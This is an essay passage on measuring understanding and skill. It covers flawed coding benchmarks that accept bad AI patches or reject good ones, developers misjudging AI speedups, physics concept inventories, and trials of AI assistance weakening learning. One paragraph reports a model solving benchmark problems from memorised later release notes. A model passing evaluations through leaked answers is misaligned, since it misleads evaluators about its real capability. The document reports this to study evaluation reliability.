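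The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches. All of these had once been judged good enough to merge, so the maintainers' verdicts were noisy too. METR therefore divided each AI model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent, so a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted scored 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower on the maintainers' verdicts than on the tests.

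Some of the rejected patches were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke another part of the program or failed to solve the problem, which the tests should have caught. Human contributors can normally respond to comments, but the agents had one attempt each and could not, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of better work. The newest model in the comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better.

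The human patches for these problems changed about 17 lines on average, so the comparison provides little evidence about large designs. A merge decision is also only a proxy for maintainability, because the maintainer makes it before anyone has built on the new code.

METR's comparison concerns tests that accept bad work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on tests that reject correct work. OpenAI took 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent. The largest group, 35.5 per cent of the problems, had tests that accepted only one particular solution. In one case the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct patch that used any other name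 failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for things missing from the description. One problem had tests for three faults but described only one of them.

The engineers found about 82 faulty problems, or 16 per cent of the full 500. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 5 to 10 per cent. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score about 84 per cent, and the best score at the time was already 80.9 per cent. As models improve, faulty problems make up a growing share of the ones they still fail, so the test gives less information about the strongest models.

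METR's maintainers rarely found this kind of error. They looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected valid work in only one. The difference is probably because OpenAI deliberately examined problems that a strong model kept failing.

OpenAI also found that models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. One required an option called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included information about that option from the release notes for a later version of the software. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

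OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken too. Some of the benchmark's tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete patch could pass. Engineers who reviewed the tasks found that 9.4 per cent had tests that checked too little, but OpenAI's own review, which relied on AI agents and a researcher, put the figure at 4.1 per cent. People and programs can overlook a missing test even when they are looking for one.

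OpenAI traces many of the faults to how the tests came about. Programmers wrote them to confirm a particular change after long discussions with colleagues, and did not intend them to define success in general. A student who practises on such tests may fail one because a sound solution differs from the one the author had in mind, and conclude that the solution is wrong.

Newer benchmarks try to measure the maintainer's judgement directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents one from the AI coding company Cognition that assesses whether a maintainer would merge the patch. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with criteria that maintainers wrote. These cover whether the patch behaves correctly, whether it breaks anything that already worked, and whether it is clean and follows the project's conventions.

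Written criteria let Cognition apply a maintainer's standards to many patches, which makes this kind of judgement faster and easier to repeat. But the criteria can cover only what maintainers thought to write down, and they are still used to assess the code as it is when submitted.

### Do developers know how well they are working?

Without outside feedback, developers have to rely on their own impressions, which can be wrong even about whether a tool saves them time. In early 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers who worked on open-source projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20 per cent. In fact they took 19 per cent longer when they were allowed to use it.

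By these figures, a developer using AI took about 119 minutes on a task that would take 100 minutes without it, and believed it had taken 80. The developers did each task only once, with AI or without it, so they could time it but couldn't tell how long it would have taken the other way. A designer who builds only one version of a system has the same problem. METR could detect the difference only by averaging over many tasks, each randomly assigned to be done with or without AI.

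The slowdown surprised METR, since the best models of the time could solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. METR's later comparison with maintainers makes it slightly less surprising, because a patch that passes the tests may still need a lot of work before a project can use it.

The result comes from the tools of early 2025 and is not a reliable guide to current ones. In February 2026, METR reported a follow-up study whose estimates leaned towards a speed-up. METR thought developers were probably gaining more from AI than they had a year earlier, but could not say how much. Many developers had refused to take part, or had withheld some tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. The withheld tasks were probably ones where they expected AI to help most, so the experiment may have underestimated the benefit.

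The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and how fast they actually worked is more relevant to learning than the speed itself. This gap comes from one small group and concerns time, so it doesn't prove that developers misjudge their designs to the same degree. But they misjudged something that METR could measure in minutes, soon after they had done the work. A designer who feels that a program is well divided is judging something harder to measure, and often has to wait years for any evidence.

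## Why is understanding hard to check?

METR could compare the developers' impressions with a record of their hours, but understanding leaves no such record. Learning happens inside a person, as *Translating the learning sciences into practice* points out, so others must infer it from what the person does, and it is hard to know what to ask the person to do.

### A ball in the air

Suppose a physics student has to work out how high a ball rises when someone throws it straight up at 20 metres a second. Gravity takes about 10 metres a second off its speed every second, so after t seconds the speed is

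v = 20 − 10t

The student gets full marks for the following answer. The ball stops rising when v = 0, after two seconds. Its average speed on the way up is 10 metres a second, so it rises 20 metres.

The teacher then asks which forces act on the ball on its way up, ignoring air resistance. The student names gravity and the force of the throw, which supposedly travels with the ball and gradually runs out. But the hand stops pushing when the ball leaves it, and from then on gravity is the only force. If an upward force stronger than gravity were acting, the ball would speed up after leaving the hand, but the student's own equation shows it slowing from the start. The student never noticed the conflict because putting numbers into the equation doesn't require thinking about which forces act.

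Someone who claims to understand the ball's motion should be able to explain it, predict it, apply the same idea to a new case and notice when somebody else gets it wrong:

| Ability | Question | Correct answer | This student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining | Why does the ball slow down? | Gravity pulls it down and nothing pushes it up | The force of the throw is running out |
| Predicting | What is its acceleration at the very top? | Still 10 m/s² downwards | Zero, because the two forces balance |
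| Applying | A puck slides across frictionless ice. What force keeps it moving? | It doesn't need one | The force of the hit |
| Noticing an error | A diagram of the rising ball has an arrow for the force of the throw. Is it right? | No, the arrow should go | Yes |

All the wrong answers come from the same belief that a moving object needs a force to keep it moving. Anyone who has pushed a heavy trolley has good reason to believe this, and a student can keep believing it through a whole course of correct calculations.

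Some of these questions are easier than others to answer without understanding. A student can repeat the textbook's explanation from memory. The puck question is a better test, but only for a student who hasn't already heard the answer.

### How physics teachers found out

In 1985 Ibrahim Halloun and David Hestenes published the results of testing large numbers of students at Arizona State University before and after introductory physics courses. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, summarises their finding that students arrived with common-sense beliefs about motion, which ordinary teaching changed very little. The four professors in the study taught in very different styles, but their students improved by about the same amount.

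Teachers had little reason to suspect this. Exams in traditional courses mostly required calculations by a standard method, and students could pass them. Students didn't complain either. Eric Mazur, a Harvard physicist, enjoyed lecturing and always got good student evaluations, according to *Life Sciences in an Integrated Curriculum*. He changed his mind about lectures only after systematic testing showed that his students gained nearly three times as much from interactive teaching.

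In 1992 Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published a successor to the Arizona test, the Force Concept Inventory, which made such comparisons common. Its multiple-choice questions about force and motion use language that someone who has never studied physics can follow. Each question has five options, so blind guessing would give an average score of 20 per cent. The wrong options come from interviews in which students explained what they thought, so a student who consistently holds the common-sense view may score below 20 per cent. A very low score is therefore a sign of a definite wrong belief, which a teacher can address, and not only of ignorance.

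Hake reports that many instructors refused to put such questions in their exams because they thought them too simple. Some instructors who thought the published results were unfair to traditional courses changed their minds after seeing how their own students did.

### Hake's survey of 6,542 students

Richard Hake, a physicist at Indiana University, asked colleagues to send him their classes' scores from before and after teaching. He received usable results for 62 courses at high schools, colleges and universities. To compare them he had to allow for different starting points, since a class that begins at 70 per cent can gain at most 30 points, while one that begins at 28 per cent can gain 72. He therefore divided each class's gain by the largest gain it could have made:

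normalised gain = (final % − initial %) / (100 − initial %)

If a class goes from 40 to 70 per cent, its normalised gain is 30/60, or 0.5. Judging by the test, the class has learned half of what it didn't already know. Across the 62 courses, normalised gain had almost no correlation with the initial score (0.02), whereas the plain gain had a correlation of −0.49, because classes that started high had less room to improve.

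| | Traditional courses | Interactive courses |
|---|---|---|
| Courses | 14 | 48 |
| Students | 2,084 | 4,458 |
| Average normalised gain | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Standard deviation between courses | 0.04 | 0.14 |

At these rates, a class that started at 40 per cent would finish at about 54 after a traditional course and 69 after an interactive one. Hake counted a course as interactive if it made substantial use of activities that gave students immediate feedback through discussion with classmates or teachers. Traditional courses relied on lectures, laboratory exercises with set instructions, and exams on routine problems.

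The difference of 0.25 is nearly twice the standard deviations in the right-hand column. That ratio isn't comparable with the effect sizes in most education research, because these standard deviations measure variation among whole courses, while those effect sizes are based on variation among individual students.

Hake's collection is not a fair sample of physics teaching. As he acknowledged, teachers are more likely to send in good results than bad ones, and nobody assigned students to courses at random. He claimed only that interactive teaching can do much better than lectures, not that it usually does. Comparisons within the same institution help a little because the students are more similar. At the five institutions where he could make them, interactive courses were ahead by 0.23 to 0.33. But teachers who volunteer to try a new method may be unusually keen, and these comparisons can't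 remove that difference.

Seven of the interactive courses did no better than traditional ones. Hake blamed poor implementation, such as untrained instructors and exams with few conceptual questions. He may be right, but he looked for these faults after seeing the low scores.

Time spent on concepts did not seem to weaken students' skill at calculation, as teachers might fear it would. Thirty of the courses also gave a harder test of problem solving, and class averages on the two tests were strongly correlated (r = 0.91). Where Hake could compare similar groups of students, the interactive courses generally did better on both.

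According to *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), the amount of published data grew about tenfold in the 18 years after Hake's survey, and researchers have repeatedly found a large advantage for interactive teaching. Results from single classes can still be unclear. In *Introduction of interactive learning into French university physics classrooms* (2013), the average gain was more than twice as high in the interactive classes, but the difference was not statistically significant.

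The French comparison also highlights the odd fact that a class's normalised gain depends on whether one averages the students' scores first or calculates each student's gain first. Suppose one student goes from 20 to 60 per cent and another slips from 90 to 80. Their individual normalised gains are 0.5 and −1, which average −0.25. But their average score rises from 55 to 70, a normalised gain of 0.33. If a researcher averages the individual gains, small losses by students near the top can outweigh everyone else's progress.

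### Mistaking ease for knowledge

The students in those lecture courses mostly didn't notice that they were confused, even though they were in a good position to. *Perceiving effort as poor learning* (2019) explains that people can't directly observe how much they are learning while they study, so they go by how it feels. One of the strongest cues is fluency, or how easily they take something in.

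How easily students follow material is often a reasonable guide to how well they understand it, because familiar material is easier to follow. But good presentation can also make material easy to follow. *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which people watched a five-minute video of a lecturer who was either fluent or awkward. In the awkward version, the lecturer avoided eye contact and spoke unclearly. Viewers of the fluent version thought they would remember more, but both groups remembered the same amount. Rereading can mislead students similarly, because a passage feels familiar the second time whether or not they could recall it the next day.

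### How does a zipper work?

People also overestimate how well they understand things they have used all their lives. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure they used:

1. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
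2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step explanation of four of them, in which each step had to cause the next.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Many later researchers have used a shorter version, in which people give the second rating right after writing their explanation. Ratings typically fall. The estimated drop, based on two of the original experiments, is about half a standard deviation (d = 0.49).

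The drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Facts are easier to judge because people can quickly test whether they remember one, such as the capital of Peru. Someone who thinks about a zipper pictures the slider going up and the teeth closing, and can mistake this for an explanation until they have to write down what the slider does to the teeth. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts interact, partly because "How does this work?" can mean either. Another possible reason is that people count what they could easily look up as something they know.

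Education doesn't remove the illusion. Gaviria and Corredor cite research by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics. Perhaps they remembered once understanding the subject, or felt that they should understand it.

Explaining how one device works can make people less confident that they understand other things too. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) asked 240 people to rate their understanding of six devices, explain one, and then rate all six again. Ratings fell both for the device they had explained and for the others. In later experiments, people who explained a zipper also became less sure that they knew how snow forms. These results cast doubt on the usual interpretation, which is that people who try to explain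 a zipper discover the gaps in their knowledge of zippers. Some of the fall might have come from people's tendency to give higher ratings the first time, but the later experiments included a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything.

A failed explanation may therefore make people more modest in general without showing them which part they are missing. The second rating is lower than the first, but it is still a self-rating and may still be inaccurate. A person who has just struggled to explain a zipper may now underestimate what they know about snow. To find out what they know, somebody has to mark their explanation or ask them a question with a known answer.

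### Learning more and feeling it less

Deslauriers and colleagues measured both learning and the feeling of learning in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week, they randomly divided the students into two groups for two classes, taught by instructors the students hadn't met. One group had an active class on static equilibrium, which concerns objects on which the forces balance, and then a lecture on fluids. The other group had a lecture on static equilibrium and then an active class on fluids.

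Both kinds of class used the same slides, handouts and example problems. In the lectures, the instructor solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active classes, students first tried each problem in small groups while the instructor went round asking questions and helping. The instructor then presented the same solution as in the lectures. At the end of each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a 12-question multiple-choice test. The person who wrote the test had seen the learning objectives but not the teaching materials.

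The 149 students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher after active classes, but rated how much they had learned 0.56 standard deviations lower. Someone who used the ratings to choose between the two kinds of class would therefore have chosen the one with lower scores. This doesn't mean that the students in a given class who felt they had learned most had learned least.

Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lectures, 14 mentioned frustration or confusion, and 10 worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. Students who thought the instructor was effective also felt they had learned more, and once Deslauriers and colleagues allowed for this, the type of class no longer predicted the feeling of learning. They take this as evidence that students were judging the smoothness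 of the teaching. The evidence is suggestive at best, because students gave both ratings on the same form, and anyone who enjoyed the class might have rated both generously.

Students took the test right after class, so the experiment did not measure what they remembered a month later, and it covered only two lessons. Students may come to trust active teaching once they see results, and Louis Deslauriers told the *Harvard Gazette* that overall evaluations had gone up in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to it.

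In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, by contrast, medical students felt they learned more in the active sessions. They already had a degree and a year of medical school, so they may have been better judges of their own learning. The Harvard results support this explanation, since students who knew more physics at the start gave ratings that matched their test scores better. *Instructor facilitation mediates students’ negative perceptions of active learning instruction* is consistent with the main Harvard finding. In classes with little group activity, 77 per cent of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 67.5 per cent in classes with a lot of it.

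Early in another course, Deslauriers and colleagues had an instructor spend 20 minutes explaining to students that fluent teaching can create a false feeling of learning. By the end of the semester, over 65 per cent of the students said they felt more positive about the effectiveness of active learning. There was no comparison class without the talk, so some of them might have changed their minds anyway.

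People can misjudge a computer's teaching in the same way. The Stanford AI Lab describes an experiment in which people learned to park a vehicle in a simulator. Some used a personalised AI training programme that encouraged them to practise reversing, which they found uncomfortable and frustrating. They rated their training less helpful than people on the ordinary programme rated theirs, but they parked better and reversed more often in the final trials. Parking is a motor skill, so the experiment doesn't show how people would judge an AI that taught them a concept.

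In another Stanford experiment, people answered college chemistry questions with help from various language models. The models that people called helpful did not always lead to the most correct answers. Some models gave confident, direct replies, which users tended to trust until they saw one that was obviously wrong. This comparison measured how accurately people answered with a model's help, not how much they learned. Even so, both results are a warning to companies that improve their products by asking users what they like.

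### What a concept test can establish

Concept tests avoid these misjudgements because they don't ask people how well they understand. But a low score is easier to interpret than a high one. Hake thought most physicists would agree that students who score low on the Force Concept Inventory lack a basic understanding of mechanics. In 1995 Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller questioned whether a high score shows that a student has one coherent idea of force. A student might know that gravity alone acts on the ball but still think that the hit keeps pushing the puck. Hestenes and Halloun defended the test, and even its critics considered it the best available.

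Guessing also inflates scores. If a student knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest blindly among five options, the expected score is

k + 0.2(1 − k)

so a score of 60 per cent would mean that the student knew only half the answers. The correction is rough, because the wrong options attract students who hold common-sense beliefs, and those students aren't guessing blindly.

Good questions take a long time to write because test writers have to interview students to learn which wrong answers they find convincing. The Force Concept Inventory came seven years after the Arizona study, and a revised version followed in 1995. By 2016 researchers had developed nearly 50 multiple-choice concept tests across dozens of physics topics. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* notes that open-ended questions give a deeper view of how students think, but are much harder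 to use with large numbers of students.

Even a good test covers only a few ideas. *Comparing large lecture mechanics curricula using the Force Concept Inventory* (2011) compared about five thousand students who took either a traditional mechanics course or a newer one called Matter & Interactions. Both groups started at about the same level, but the traditional students averaged 71.3 per cent at the end, significantly higher than the others. The scores alone don't show whether the newer course taught mechanics less well or spent its time on ideas that the test doesn't include.

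Teachers can also teach to the test. Students who have gone through the ball question in a lesson can get it right in the exam by remembering the answer, so the result doesn't show that they understand it. Hake asked the instructors in his survey about this, and all 22 who completed the questionnaire for interactive courses thought they had avoided it. This is weak evidence, because instructors would be unlikely to admit otherwise. His better argument is that the questions are so elementary that students who had practised them should have done very well, yet no course achieved a normalised gain above 0.69. He still recommended keeping the tests as secure as medical school entrance exams, or drawing the questions from a large pool so that instructors couldn't know which ones would appear.

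### Is understanding as testable as any other skill?

One could reply that tests of other skills have the same limits. A driving examiner watches a few manoeuvres on a few roads, and learners practise exactly those manoeuvres, but we still think driving can be tested. If understanding is the ability to explain, predict, apply and notice errors, good questions can test each of these abilities. On this view, understanding seemed hard to check in physics only because teachers had been asking for calculations.

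The history of the Force Concept Inventory supports much of this, because a test that a computer can mark revealed misunderstandings that experienced professors had missed. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) makes a related argument about research, where nobody has an answer key. It argues that scientists can uncover illusions of understanding by stating a theory as a formal model, which forces them to spell out what they would otherwise leave vague, and by preregistration, which means recording their hypotheses and planned analysis before they see the data. A failed prediction then exposes a gap that a fluent explanation might have hidden.

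But the physics test had an advantage that most knowledge work lacks. Newton's laws were three centuries old, every physicist agreed on the answers, and thousands of students made the same few mistakes each year. The test's writers could therefore include wrong answers that would tempt the next class. A team trying to understand why its customers are leaving is asking a question that nobody has answered before and that may never come up again in the same form. By the time anyone could write a good test of the team's understanding, the team would have moved on to another problem.

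Some professional understanding can still be tested. A colleague could ask the engineer at the online shop which files would have to change if one country altered its tax rate, then check the answer by making the change in a copy of the program. That would show within an afternoon whether the engineer understood the program. It wouldn't show whether putting the tax rules with payments was a good design, because the engineer could name all eleven files correctly even if it wasn't.

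## What happens to skill when AI does the hard part?

The engineer at the online shop could name the eleven files only because of long experience with the program. An AI assistant can now write such a program and decide how to divide it up, and an engineer who lets it might not know where the tax rules are. The engineer might also learn from the assistant's choices, and only testing the engineer without the assistant can show which happens.

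### Answers and hints

A student stuck on 3(x + 4) = 21 can ask a chatbot, which will usually write out the whole solution. A tutoring program built on the same AI model might instead ask what the 3 multiplies. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested both kinds of help with high-school students in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). According to the summary in Yao's *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), an ordinary ChatGPT interface raised students' practice grades by 48 per cent but lowered their grades in exams taken without AI by 17 per cent. The hint-giving tutor also raised practice grades but did not lower exam grades.

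Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that the tutor only partly removed the harm. Neither account includes a finding that students who used the tutor scored higher on the exam than those who had practised without AI. On this evidence, hints made AI help less harmful but no better than ordinary practice.

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6, and then three more. One group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had already given it each problem and the solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar disappeared without warning before the last three. Everyone got the same pay however many problems they solved, and anyone could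 skip a problem. The other two experiments followed the same plan, but the last one used reading questions from practice tests for American university entrance.

| Unaided problems | People analysed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
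| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first row probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, because such people might not know how to do fractions. But people with AI who couldn't do fractions could still pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it, so the group without AI lost far more of its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers instead based exclusions on three easy problems that everybody did before the AI appeared. The gap then shrank from 17 points to 6 (d = 0.20).

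Skipped problems account for about half of each gap. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people get used to instant answers, ordinary effort feels slow, and that people who haven't tried a problem don't find out what they can do. Some participants may also have been annoyed at losing their help. To allow for this, the second experiment gave the comparison group a sidebar too, showing solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

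Both groups saw the correct solution whenever they submitted a wrong answer, so the people without AI tried each problem, learned whether they were right, and saw their mistakes corrected. Liu and colleagues therefore compared this whole process with getting the answer first, and did not test struggle without feedback. People who copied correct answers also had few errors of their own to correct, so the results can't separate the value of trying from the value of being corrected.

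The experiments also did not measure lasting learning. They tested people immediately after taking the AI away, on arithmetic that most adults had seen at school. This kind of loss might disappear overnight or accumulate over months of use.

How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61 per cent said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, close to the 77 per cent solved by the comparison group, who never had AI. However, people chose how to use the AI. The 12 per cent who said they had ignored it solved 89 per cent, more than the comparison group, although both had practised alone. They can't have learned anything from an AI they didn't use, so they were probably better at fractions or keener from the start, even though the three easy problems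 had shown no significant difference. People who ask for hints may differ from people who ask for answers in the same way.

### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied 52 people, mostly working programmers, who had never used Trio and so had something new to learn. Trio is a library (a collection of ready-made code) for the programming language Python. It lets a program do other work while it waits, for example, for a file to arrive.

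The programmers had 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and then a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Short instructions explained the ideas, and everyone could search the web. Half of the programmers, chosen at random, also had a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz, without AI, on finding bugs, reading code and understanding concepts.

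The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.74). Shen and Tamkin call this a 17 per cent difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The AI did not save a significant amount of time on average, but all 26 people with it finished both tasks, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

The gap was largest on the questions about finding bugs. Programmers without AI had also run into more errors during the tasks, typically three instead of one. Many were typing slips, but some involved the ideas that the quiz tested. For example, in Trio a programmer has to write `await` before calling a function that may pause. If the word is missing, Python prepares the function but never runs it, and prints a warning. A programmer who gets that warning has to work out what `await` is for, while one whose assistant has already written the line correctly has no particular reason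 to.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Shen and Tamkin had not planned to split the scores by type of question, and they did not randomly assign the errors.

They also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| What the programmers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked for the code and used it as the answer | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
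| Began with a question or two, then handed over all the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked for code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The average of these scores, weighted by the number of people, is 51 per cent. The whole AI group scored about 15 points lower than the programmers without AI, who must therefore have averaged about 66. So the seven who asked only about concepts learned about as much as people without AI, in about the same time. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 33 per cent and account for the entire loss.

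These groups are tiny, and the 86 per cent comes from two people. The programmers also chose their own way of working, so those who kept asking the AI to fix their code may have been the ones who understood least to begin with. That would explain both why they kept asking and why they scored 24 per cent.

Some of the programmers typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. This took longer, but they did no better on the quiz, so the extra effort of copying was not productive struggle.

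Unlike the Harvard physics students, these programmers had some idea of how much they were learning. Those who worked without AI rated their learning higher than those who used it, and some of the AI users wrote afterwards that they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding.

The session took about an hour, and the quiz followed immediately. Participants earned a flat $150, were told to finish as fast as possible, and didn't need Trio afterwards. GPT-4o is now an old model, and participants used it through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which can write and test a whole program while the user does very little. That is a reasonable guess, but a newer system might also explain its code better. The experiment also had no group that got help from a person, so a colleague who handed over finished code might have done just as much harm.

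### Three months of patent law

One session can't show how using AI at work every day affects people. In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed patent lawyers at 11 American firms for three months. A patent's claims are the sentences that define what it protects, and a careless word in one can be expensive. If a claim for a folding chair says the hinge must be steel, a competitor may be free to sell the same chair with an aluminium hinge. Lawyers usually need years of supervised drafting before they can write claims that hold up.

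The fullest description of the design is a Korean summary, 박정환's *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The researchers randomly gave 90 of the 133 lawyers a Google writing tool that could rewrite sentences, look for inconsistencies and comment on a draft as an editor or an expert might. The other 43 worked without AI writing tools. After about 10 days, and again after about 90, all 133 drafted part of a patent for an invention they hadn't seen before, and the AI group could use the tool. At the end, everyone also corrected a draft full of mistakes, and nobody could use AI for this task. Two attorneys from another firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had written it.

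| Task | Lead of the AI group, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Drafting with AI, day 10 | 0.34 |
| Drafting with AI, day 90 | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft without AI, all lawyers | 0.32 |
| The same, lawyers with at least seven years' experience | 0.45 |
| The same, lawyers with less experience | No average gain |

On average, the lawyers who had used AI did better on the unaided task than those who had not, according to a newsletter, The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026). This is the opposite of what happened with fractions and Trio.

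The gain went to the senior lawyers. Juniors had improved most while using the tool, but on the unaided task they averaged no higher than juniors who had never used it. According to Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, the juniors who had used it had more strong scores and more weak ones. David Autor, the MIT economist who led the trial, told Fortune that AI was "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer", because only people who already had the foundations improved their own skill. A senior lawyer can judge an AI draft against hundreds of earlier patents, while a junior has less to compare it with and may accept a sentence without seeing why it works.

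The evidence for this account is very thin when it comes to juniors. Only 24 did the unaided task, seven of them in the group without AI. By a rough calculation, comparing 17 people with seven gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations in either direction, so the trial could have missed a gain as large as the seniors' or an equally large loss. A handful of unusually good or bad papers could also have produced the split in the juniors' scores.

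There are other reasons for caution. The preregistered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), had lawyers correcting drafts in both rounds. As 박정환 describes the trial, they did so only at the end, so there is no record of how well each lawyer reviewed drafts at the start. The faulty draft was also AI-written, so lawyers who had spent three months reading AI-written text may have become good at spotting its typical mistakes, a useful skill but a narrower one than legal judgement.

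About a third of the lawyers did not finish, and the dropout rate was similar in both groups. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, adds that Google paid for the trial and employs all six of Autor's co-authors. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that three months is too short to establish effects on a career.

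### Years of practice on Codeforces

Yao's own study covers eight years but doesn't randomly assign participants. It uses Codeforces, a website where programmers solve practice problems and enter rated contests. The site doesn't effectively prevent AI use. Some of its users also reach the finals of two international contests, the ICPC for university teams and the IOI for school students, where supervisors are in the room and contestants can't use AI.

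Codeforces doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for signs of it in the practice records of 10,419 people: a higher share of problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries after an error. The main difficulty with the study is that someone who had simply become a better programmer would show the same signs as someone who let a chatbot write the program.

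Among users who had not reached the finals, a pattern one standard deviation stronger after ChatGPT's release was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, or roughly 6 per cent of the group's average gain. Among finalists, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. By contrast, among ICPC contestants who had started in the AI era, those whose practice had moved further towards the pattern had teams that did better without AI, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.055).

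Yao suggests that AI can either replace practice or support it. Suppose two users both start solving most problems at the first attempt. One submits the chatbot's program, while the other asks the chatbot to explain an algorithm and then writes the program alone. Their records look alike, but only the second user is likely to get through qualifying rounds without AI, so the finalists would mostly be people who had used AI to learn.

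The interpretation fits the results, but Yao does not claim that AI caused them. The change in practice habits did not coincide closely with the release of ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot, an earlier AI tool for programmers. Contestants who were going to do well anyway may also have been the ones whose first attempts were improving. The study is more convincing as a warning about judging people by their practice records, because a long list of problems solved at the first attempt is now weaker evidence of skill than it used to be.

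### Deskilling in medicine

The programmers who learned Trio risked never gaining a skill. Experienced people can also lose skills they already have, which researchers call deskilling. The best-known example comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied what happened after clinics introduced such a system. According to Yao, the rate at which doctors detected adenomas in procedures without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. In a thousand examinations, doctors would find adenomas in about 60 fewer patients. Doctors who get used to seeing the spots marked may search less actively without the marks, much as a tennis player can come to rely on a coach's announcements.

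But this was an observational study that compared one period with another, and Liu and colleagues count it among evidence that is largely correlational. Later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier. Even if the AI caused the fall, we can't tell from the figures whether the doctors had lost the ability to recognise adenomas or only the habit of looking carefully, which might come back within days of switching the system off.

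Trainees, by contrast, may never acquire the skill at all. Yuhe Ke and colleagues call this "never-skilling" in a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article. It has happened without generative AI. Yao describes research by Matthew Beane on robotic surgery, where the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and needs less help from the trainee. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found unofficial ways to practise.

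### When people learn more with AI

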